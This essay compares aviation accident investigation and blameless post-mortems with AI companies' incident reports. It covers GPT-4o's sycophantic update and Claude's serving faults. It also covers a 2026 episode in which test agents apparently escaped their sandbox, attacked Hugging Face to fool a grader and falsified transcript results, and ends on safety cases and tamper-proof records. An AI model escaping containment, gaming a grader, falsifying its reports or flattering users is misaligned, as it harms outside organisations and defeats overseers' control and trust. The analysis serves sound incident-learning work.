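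This comparison is limited because ordinary practices can also be dangerous. Foam hit the shuttle on every mission, so comparing Columbia with the flights that returned would have made the foam look harmless. Wynne gives investigators a good reason not to treat every departure from the rules as a cause, but they still have to work out what each practice could do to the system.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

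In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance. Aloha replied that it had met every official requirement and that its maintenance was not unusual, which is the defence Wynne's argument would suggest.

Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks the deeper cause was a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. Boeing had divided the fuselage into 10-inch panels with metal straps between them, so that a tear would open a small flap and release the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers thought inspectors would find any crack caused by metal fatigue long before it grew that large. But on the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into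 one long crack that the straps could not contain.

Boeing's engineers had tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had poorly bonded joints that let in salt water.

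Downer's argument has four premises:

1. Engineers have to build on theories and assumptions about how materials behave.
2. Tests cannot prove these beliefs completely, because a test simplifies the world and engineers must decide what to leave out.
3. A false belief can therefore have good evidence behind it, and nothing need distinguish it from a true one beforehand.
4. Some accidents happen because engineers' beliefs are false.

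He concludes that some accidents happen even though engineers had good reasons for their beliefs, and calls these "epistemic accidents". He thinks no procedure can eliminate them, though engineers can learn from each one and prevent a repeat. He expects them to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience.

Downer is probably right that some accidents happen because engineers held a well-supported belief that was false. This does not strictly follow, since every accident caused by a false belief could in principle have come from a careless one. But it would be very surprising if engineers' well-supported beliefs were never false in a way that mattered. It is harder to show that a particular accident happened this way.

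Critics can point to warnings about the Aloha aircraft, but Downer argues that these look alarming only in hindsight. Engineers knew that some early 737s had poor bonding that led to cracks, and in 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration had ordered airlines to inspect some of the joints. The NTSB also learned that a passenger had noticed a crack while boarding and told nobody. In Downer's view, though, an inspector who believed that cracks grew slowly and that the straps would contain them could see a small crack without considering it urgent.

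Downer's reply explains the inspectors' behaviour better than it explains the testing. Once engineers knew about the faulty joints, they had a reason to doubt whether tests on a well-bonded fuselage applied to aircraft like Aloha's. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but it was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii. A test on a badly bonded one might have revealed the problem. Downer says that Aloha illustrates his argument but that the argument does not depend on it.

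If he is right about even a few accidents, a safety case could describe every test truthfully and completely and still reach a false conclusion. Its author could help readers by stating the conditions of each test. An airline in Hawaii, for example, could have questioned a test described as "new fuselage, properly bonded, dry air."

### Hindsight and the decision to stop

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects how they judge the people who didn't. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to think that the ending they had heard had been more likely all along, and they could not ignore it when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't heard it.

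Anyone who knows that Flight 90 crashed will probably hear "that's not right" as a warning. An investigator can reduce this bias by working forwards and listing what each person could see at each moment. For the first officer, the list would include two thrust gauges that agreed. Vaughan did this for nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, but her book took about ten years to finish, and few investigators have that long.

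Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace an accident, because every cause has causes of its own. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that there is no objective rule for where to stop. In practice, investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach something familiar enough to count as an explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix.

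On Flight 90, the thrust was too low because ice had made the gauge wrong, and the ice formed because the engine anti-ice system was off. An investigator could stop there, since forgetting a switch is a familiar error and an airline can retrain its pilots. The NTSB went further and cited the crew's limited experience of flying jets in winter. It could then have asked why the airline had given them that flight.

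Investigators who want to prevent the next accident can reasonably stop at a cause that can be fixed, but it is a mistake to treat that cause as the whole explanation. A developer that finds a bug in its scoring code, for example, can fix it the same day and may never ask why nobody had looked at what the graders received.

Investigation manuals can also influence what investigators find. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight manuals and found that all were based on the assumption that a combination of causes leads step by step to an accident. Their instructions were to look for these causes among people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers summed up the effect as "what you look for is what you find". However, they studied only the contents of the manuals and did not compare teams using different manuals to investigate the same accident.

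American and French investigators both published conclusions about the 1994 crash of a French-built ATR 72 at Roselawn, Indiana, so their accounts can be compared. According to Galison, the Americans blamed the manufacturer for not telling airlines enough about how the aircraft behaved in freezing rain, and the French authorities for poor oversight. The French blamed the crew for staying too long in icy conditions outside the aircraft's certified limits, and criticised the American regulator. Both worked under the same international convention, so their manuals are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, and each side also had an aviation industry to protect.

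### Blameless post-mortems

Investigating a software outage is easier in one respect, because the engineers who dealt with it are usually back at work the next day. The system has also logged many of their commands and messages, but not what they were thinking, so the review depends on their being frank about it.

John Allspaw, who then ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made blameless post-mortems widely known in a 2012 article. He wanted engineers to describe what they saw, expected and assumed as well as what they did. Google's 2016 handbook on running large services tells post-mortem authors to assume that everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had.

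This assumption protects against hindsight because it makes the author ask why an action seemed sensible at the time. It is occasionally wrong, because someone did know better. An author who avoids blaming anyone can also stop too early, naming a faulty line of code as the cause and leaving out the staff cuts that meant nobody checked it.

For his 2015 master's thesis at Lund University, Allspaw used logs, chat messages and interviews to reconstruct how a team of engineers at Etsy had handled one outage. The engineers first looked for a recent change to the software that could explain the trouble. When they found none, they searched more widely, and they tended to test explanations that resembled a recent outage or one they remembered as especially painful. The evidence is detailed but covers a single outage at one company. Allspaw was a senior manager there, so his colleagues may have been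 careful about what they told him.

David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, worked with Allspaw and others to compare outages at several companies. Their 2017 report, *STELLA*, points out that engineers never see running software directly. They infer what it is doing from screens, logs and the results of commands, so each has a different and incomplete picture of the system. During an outage they have to discover which parts of those pictures are wrong. Marisa Grayson, who trained with Woods, examined four outages and traced how engineers proposed, tested and dropped explanations.

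A written review can easily omit nearly all of what the engineers did. Suppose a team spends three hours on an outage and considers nine explanations. The team wastes an hour on one explanation because it resembles last year's failure, and succeeds only because an engineer from another team happens to read the chat and recognises an error message. The review might record when the alert fired, when the team identified a bad setting, and when they repaired it. A colleague who reads it will know to check that setting, but won't know that the team relied on chance help that may not be available next time.

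In a 2016 guide, Allspaw and two colleagues at Etsy advised discussion leaders to find out how events had looked to each person before the group turns to repairs. The order matters because once a group has agreed on a repair, people tend to remember the outage as a search for the fault they now know about. Eight of the team's nine explanations then seem like distractions, although the team could not tell at the time which one was right.

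## What do AI companies' incident reports say about their engineers' work?

Most readers of an AI company's published incident report can't ask the engineers for missing details, as colleagues can after reading an outage review, so they depend much more on what the author chose to include. When reading any such report, they can ask who acted, what those people believed at the time, which decisions the author explains, where the explanation of causes ends, and which claims no outsider can check.

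### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much attention to "short-term feedback". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the second account, published on 2 May, and likened it to a good post-mortem of an outage.

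The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that engineers had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score answers during reinforcement learning. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

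Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but its pre-launch tests did not measure it. The company launched the update because the trial users liked it, and it now says this was the wrong call.

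Few published post-mortems describe a decision this clearly, with the evidence on each side and the reason for the choice. The testers also had some tacit knowledge, since they sensed a fault they could not name. But "We then had a decision to make" could describe a long argument or one manager's choice, and OpenAI does not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them.

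Readers also can't tell how unusual the doubts were. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Overruling the testers was reasonable if they had felt that most of these updates were slightly off and users had been happy anyway, but rash if they had never raised such doubts before. OpenAI could have said which was true without naming anyone.

OpenAI traces the problem to a missing test but barely explains why the test was missing. It says only that its research on related problems had not yet become part of the launch process, which mostly restates the gap. It has promised to block launches over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. This promise is sensible, but it will be hard to keep when a tester has a vague worry and all the measurements look good.

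### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three separate faults, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Period | Models affected | Share of requests affected |
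|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | From 25 or 26 August; engineers removed the change between 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

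The first fault grew much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

Engineers exposed the third fault by removing a workaround. They had added it in December 2024, after noticing that their software occasionally dropped the most likely next word. The following August, they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, fixed it, and removed the workaround because they believed they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been keeping a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, from making Claude's answers worse. Anthropic explains what the engineers believed and why they acted on it, so a reader can see that removing the workaround was a reasonable mistake.

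Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated error, so a damaged answer can still be right. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they often could not examine the answers people complained about.

Anthropic also blames its reliance on "noisy" tests, in which chance variation can hide a small fault. As a rough example, suppose a test has 500 questions and Claude normally gets 80% right. Chance alone will move the score by about 1.8 percentage points in a typical run, while a fault that completely spoils 0.8% of answers will lower it by only about 0.6 points. Even a much more precise test would have missed the first fault if Anthropic ran it on servers that were receiving the right requests. The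 company has since promised to test continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Anthropic had earlier described the first fault on its status page as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, a phrase Willison quoted on 9 September. In the post-mortem eight days later, it said that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had received at least one affected answer. Both statements can be true. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 requests, as programmers easily can in a month, has about a 30% chance of getting at least one affected answer. In practice the errors clustered, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. The description of requests was accurate, but users who wanted to know whether the fault had affected them needed the percentage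 of users affected.

The post-mortem has small inconsistencies. It dates one change to both 25 and 26 August. It is dated 17 September but records that the repair had reached Amazon's platform "by September 18". Perhaps someone updated the page later, or recorded a planned step as finished. Neither inconsistency affects the explanation. It matters more that readers cannot check Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers Claude's quality because of heavy demand.

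### Two reports on the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test took place in a sealed-off environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

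OpenAI and METR each published a report on 26 August. OpenAI's has 37 pages and METR's has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee carried out the outside investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so nobody had reconciled the differences between the two reports.

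| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why they attacked | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to find out how the scoring program worked |
| Tasks that may have been impossible | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 | The authors of the test estimate 30% to 40% |
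| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified results, all in small trials |
| Origins in training | Training had rewarded similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Staff's response to earlier warnings | A few sentences | Outside the agreed scope |

The disagreement about motive matters for prevention. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report supports this. METR found from the agents' reasoning that they already had a way to produce the answers but expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not earned, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. If METR is right, the agents attacked another company largely to get around a check that OpenAI was not running, and keeping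 the answers off the internet would not have removed their main motive.

OpenAI's and METR's statements about tampering are hard to reconcile. METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent erased anything from the record, which is consistent with what METR saw. Both reports rely heavily on these transcripts, so OpenAI should clarify what it meant.

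OpenAI's report better explains how the agents came to behave this way. Some training tasks could not be completed as intended because a file was missing or a tool did not work. Agents sometimes earned a reward for getting round the problem by probing the computers they were running on, and in at least one training run such probing became more common. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all. It does not say how many faulty tasks its engineers had found, or whether they knew before July that much of ExploitGym might be impossible.

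### The people in the two reports

The agents' actions fill most of OpenAI's report. The decisions of its staff before the attack take up much less space:

1. Around 26 May, a team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission.
2. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
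3. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared service. They took it offline and replaced it.
4. At that time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.
5. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice on 27 June. The staff may have thought that the agents could not get out, or that strange behaviour was to be expected in a hacking test. They may also not have wanted to waste an expensive run. Each explanation would need a different fix, such as better information about the network, clearer instructions, or more authority for whoever is on call. It would also help to know how often these tests set off alerts, because this alert may have seemed less alarming that day than it does in hindsight.

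OpenAI also does not explain why the leaders did not know in July about something one team had seen in May and others had investigated in June. It does not say who approved the restart or what that person knew.

The report ends with a chronology of nearly 70 events, which omits the team's observation in May, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI fairly describes it as a list of key technical events, but a reader who turns to it first will see agents doing almost everything and staff mostly cleaning up.

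OpenAI still deserves credit for including these decisions. Their inclusion is the main reason Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI also acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is less reassuring than it looks, because an alert had already reached staff on 27 June and they let the run continue. A new rule for responding to alerts is more promising. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required them to pause the run.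 However, OpenAI does not explain why they did not stop it in June.

METR's report contains even less about the staff, although its investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents and the data. The report identifies agents by the names they chose for themselves and quotes their thoughts. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked, so METR could read it weeks later. The people on call on 27 June presumably left no comparable record, so an investigator would have to ask them.

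METR also found that at about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Neither report explains why. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, though it did not examine the ends of those transcripts. OpenAI says it first suspected its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the stoppage was probably not a response to the attack. It may have been a crash or a scheduled limit. If so, an ordinary technical event slowed the attack more than any decision OpenAI describes from those days.

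### What METR could not check

METR's work at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the on-call decision, although it was made within those dates, because METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation. METR saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from the days in between.

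OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced what it wrote and redacted. It stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure helps readers take this pressure into account.

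The quantity of evidence was another problem. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR found that the model made mistakes and sometimes judged the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators checked what they could by hand, and doubt they could have covered so much material any other way.

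One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, most of the questions METR wants a full investigation to answer are about the models: what they reasoned, whether they deceived anyone, and which training runs were responsible. Even with unlimited access, an investigator who worked only from this list could fail to ask why the staff on call let the run continue.

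### Misconfigured tests and a late notice

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only inside the company.

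Incident reports often use the word "misconfigured", which describes the state of a system rather than anybody's work. The engineer who set up a test may have believed it was sealed off from the internet, or may have known it had access and expected the model to stay within its instructions. A second engineer may or may not have checked the settings. Unless the developer finds out which of these happened, it could make the same mistake in its next test.

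OpenAI learned of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but was late in telling the Australian government. Such a delay can have innocent causes, such as wanting to be sure of the facts, or much worse ones. To judge it, readers need to know when the access happened, when someone at the company first saw signs of it, when someone understood those signs, and when the company told those affected. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face gives all of these dates. The attack ended on 13 July, an alert on 19 July led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they recognised the connection and told Hugging Face. A legal deadline for reporting is of limited use unless it is clear which of these dates the deadline runs from.

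### The Uber crash

The NTSB investigated an accident involving an AI system still in development. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The NTSB reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was heading. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, to stop the car reacting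 violently to false alarms.

These are design decisions, and the NTSB gives the engineers' reasons for some of them. It also reports that Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one, and that managers could watch recordings of operators at work but rarely did. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. As contributing factors, it cited Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacent, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

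Carl Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, reanalysed the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He sorted the sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew or could know) and cultural. He doesn't treat any of them as the "probable cause", so the operator's lapse no longer comes first but appears alongside the decisions that left her alone to watch a machine that seldom needed her to intervene, a job in which most people's attention would eventually wander.

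Macrae worked from published investigation reports, so he could reinterpret Uber's decisions but was unlikely to discover one that investigators had missed. His categories are also broad enough to fit almost any accident. Still, he could challenge the NTSB's emphasis because the NTSB had published so much. Nobody could do the same for the advice OpenAI's staff gave on 27 June, because there is only one sentence about it.

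### Powers and genre

These reports differ partly because their investigators have different powers. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, chooses its own questions and publishes its findings without the company's approval. Companies help it interpret technical data but take no part in its analysis. Unlike METR, it does not need to be invited to its next investigation. These differences largely explain why the NTSB could write about Uber's managers while METR wrote almost entirely about OpenAI's agents.

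OpenAI had the power to find out what it left out of its own report. It could ask its on-call staff what they had been thinking more easily than any federal investigator could. It also knew who its testers were, so it could ask them about their doubts about GPT-4o. These omissions have more to do with the genre. A security report is usually an account of an intruder's steps, written so that other defenders can learn from them, and OpenAI's report is a similar account of its agents' steps. People who write blameless post-mortems often use "we" or leave the person out altogether. But a company can withhold someone's name and still explain their decision, as Anthropic did with the workaround.

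Legal risk is probably also a factor. American law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but a company's published account of its own mistakes has no such general protection. Outside lawyers worked on OpenAI's response to the attack. A careful lawyer might approve a page about a software flaw but cut a paragraph about why an employee let the run continue.

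## How much of the missing work can better records recover?

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026, a month after its report on the Hugging Face attack, and many of them concern records. Under these guidelines, staff should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, trace every use of a misbehaving model, and put objections in writing before a run starts. Such measures can recover a lot of missing work, especially settings and commands, which computers can record with little effort. The reasons for a decision are harder to recover because they have to come from the people who made it, who can't always state them.

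### Checks, settings and data histories

Automatic checks work best against misstatements. If a safety case includes the claim that graders never received the model's reasoning, an engineer can write a program that inspects everything sent to a grader and stops the run if it finds reasoning. OpenAI used a similar check to discover that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning, but only after it had trained the models.

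The check has to examine what reached the grader or the model, because the result can be wrong even when the code is right. Marin's corrected code would have passed a check, but the stored copy of the data still contained the leaked maths questions, which a search would have found. A check also covers only the rule it was written to enforce, so one that stops reasoning from reaching graders does not prevent a model from picking up habits from earlier models.

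Versioned settings mainly prevent omissions, because the software saves a dated copy of the settings whenever an engineer changes one. This history would have shown exactly when Marin's protective filter was off, and which of Hugging Face's two figures for the same setting was right. For Model M, it would show the forty abandoned prompts and the six discarded tasks, but not why the engineers stopped at forty prompts.

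Saved code also stops working quickly. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024), Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen tried to rerun thousands of notebooks (files that combine code with its results). They could install the required software for 10,388 of them. Of these, only 1,203 ran without errors, and 879, about one in twelve, gave the same results as before. An AI company has more reason than a biologist to keep old code running, but it would need to store the software the code depends on as well as the settings.

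OpenAI's guidelines extend the idea to data. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that engineers should be able to identify everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. This would help both Anthropic and OpenAI, because their newer models learn partly from older ones. Finding the affected data is much easier than undoing its effect on a finished model, which may require retraining it.

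A developer can also attach these records directly to the claims in a safety case. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes a prototype in which each safety claim is a small data file containing the property claimed, the measure used, the score, the test conditions and a hash of the model tested. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. If engineers replace the model, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and the software can block the release. This check would catch the system card that describes tests on a version from three weeks earlier.

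The prototype also has rules for combining claims, and these still require judgement. In Zhao's example, two models vote on an answer. One withstands attack 80% of the time and the other 60%, and a rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower score, 60%. But two voters have a majority only when they agree, and in the worst case both withstand attack just 80% + 60% − 100% = 40% of the time. Someone has to notice that the 60% score is conservative only under some ways of settling ties.

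### Transcripts that nobody can alter

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where staff can add records but not edit them. This protects against agents that cover their tracks and against people who tidy a file by accident. A developer can get similar protection by chaining the records together. Each record gets a hash computed from its own contents and the previous hash:

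h(n) = H(h(n − 1), record n).

In a hash chain, changing a record changes its hash and every later one. If the developer gives an outsider the latest hash every evening, it can't rewrite last month's transcripts without the outsider being able to tell.

Neither method ensures that a record is accurate. Write-once storage would have preserved the falsified results that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts. It also preserves the agent's commands and the computer's replies, so an investigator can compare them with the results the agent reported.

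Transcripts also leave out most of what people do. OpenAI's guidelines cover the transcripts of agents in training, testing and internal use, but those transcripts would not explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June. METR seems to agree that transcripts are insufficient. Its proposed approach to investigations also includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

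The simplest remedy would be for the person on call to write two sentences at the time about what they decided and why. This would take a minute, and nobody could later revise the explanation to fit the outcome.

### Written dissents

OpenAI's guidelines require someone other than the author to write a "dissent report" on each safety case. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the dissenter looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

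A dissent records the best reasons against a decision, which no log contains. Requiring a response to it may matter more than the dissent itself. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and added no new safeguards. The warning was already in writing, so a better record would have helped only if it obliged someone to address the substance of the warning.

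Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the dissents as "pre-mortems", exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the exercise in 2010 by asking students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. It lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people start out overconfident, as a team that has spent months preparing a training run probably does.

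Mowshowitz also wants to give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. This would involve people who know more about the work. It would also make it easier for one mistaken person to stop a sound run, though that would do much less harm than letting a dangerous one continue.

Dissents capture tacit knowledge less well. The testers who felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off could not have explained much in a report, and a training team could easily have answered their objection. A developer could let people register a doubt without giving a reason, and track how often each person's doubts proved justified. After thirty or forty launches, it would know whose unexplained doubts were reason enough to delay a release.

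### Templates and what happened to model cards

A template helps an author remember what to include. In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A heading such as "tasks discarded, with reasons" would have brought the six missing tasks into the Model M safety case. Templates therefore prevent omissions that their designers foresaw.

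They may also help the author think. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Joshua Clymer's view that most of the value of safety cases will come from making researchers think more clearly. His example is that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use the system. A template with a heading for rare failures would prompt every author to consider such problems. It would do nothing about confirmation bias, another concern raised in the post.

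The best evidence on templates comes from model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short, standard descriptions of a model's uses, tests and limits. In a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that most of the popular models had one. Card authors usually completed the section on training. They were least likely to complete those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, though the last two are the sections a reader would most want when judging a risk.

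More recent surveys of commercial developers are no more encouraging. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 widely used AI agents. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the questions, so it isn't clear that the companies disclosed less. Both surveys also measure only what developers published, so they could miss excellent records that a company keeps private.

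There is much less evidence about who reads these documents. Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that previously had poor cards or none, and downloads of those models then rose somewhat. This suggests that some people look at the cards when choosing a model, but it does not show that anyone reads the section on limitations or changes their plans because of it.

Evidence about upkeep is also thin. For a 2022 study, Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and found that they documented their data ad hoc, with little thought for later needs. People who write documentation often get little benefit from it themselves, so it is easy to postpone. OpenAI says its new requirements, including safety cases, slow the release of its models, but it has not said by how much.

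### Safety cases that change with the system

Even a complete safety case can become false when the system changes. Blockport notes that OpenAI's commitments in Europe require it to revise a model's report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. The September guidelines go further for training. Bu reports that they require OpenAI to immediately start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs if anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

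*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes that developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case and use software to monitor them. Suppose a case for a coding agent assumes that staff review 95% of its changes within a day. If the share falls to 80%, the software flags the assumption and every claim that depends on it. Lee and colleagues propose similar tools. One would update the case after each test, another would let a regulator check it, and a public registry would keep the approved versions.

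Software that identifies which evidence a model change affects could save a lot of work. Suppose a safety case has 200 pieces of evidence and the developer produces a new version of the model every week. If an engineer needs two hours per piece to check whether it still applies, the weekly review takes 400 hours, or ten engineers working full time. If the software can show that a change affects only 15 pieces, the review takes 30 hours.

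The saving depends on whether the software can identify what a change affects. Further training to make a model write better code could also make it better at breaking into networks, and the diagram may not connect the two. Companies that build products on someone else's model face another difficulty. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the safety case then describes the old version.

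Automatic updates can also hide the history that readers need. If the software replaces each test result with the latest one, a reader sees a safety case in which everything passes, but not that the model failed in March or that the developer loosened the limit in April. The developer should keep every approved version and publish a list of the changes.

A different approach is to require a new argument whenever a model crosses a set level of capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed this for the whole industry. OpenAI favours basing the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from reasoning in steps. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a level set by perplexity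 alone. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with its own internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

### Replication as a test

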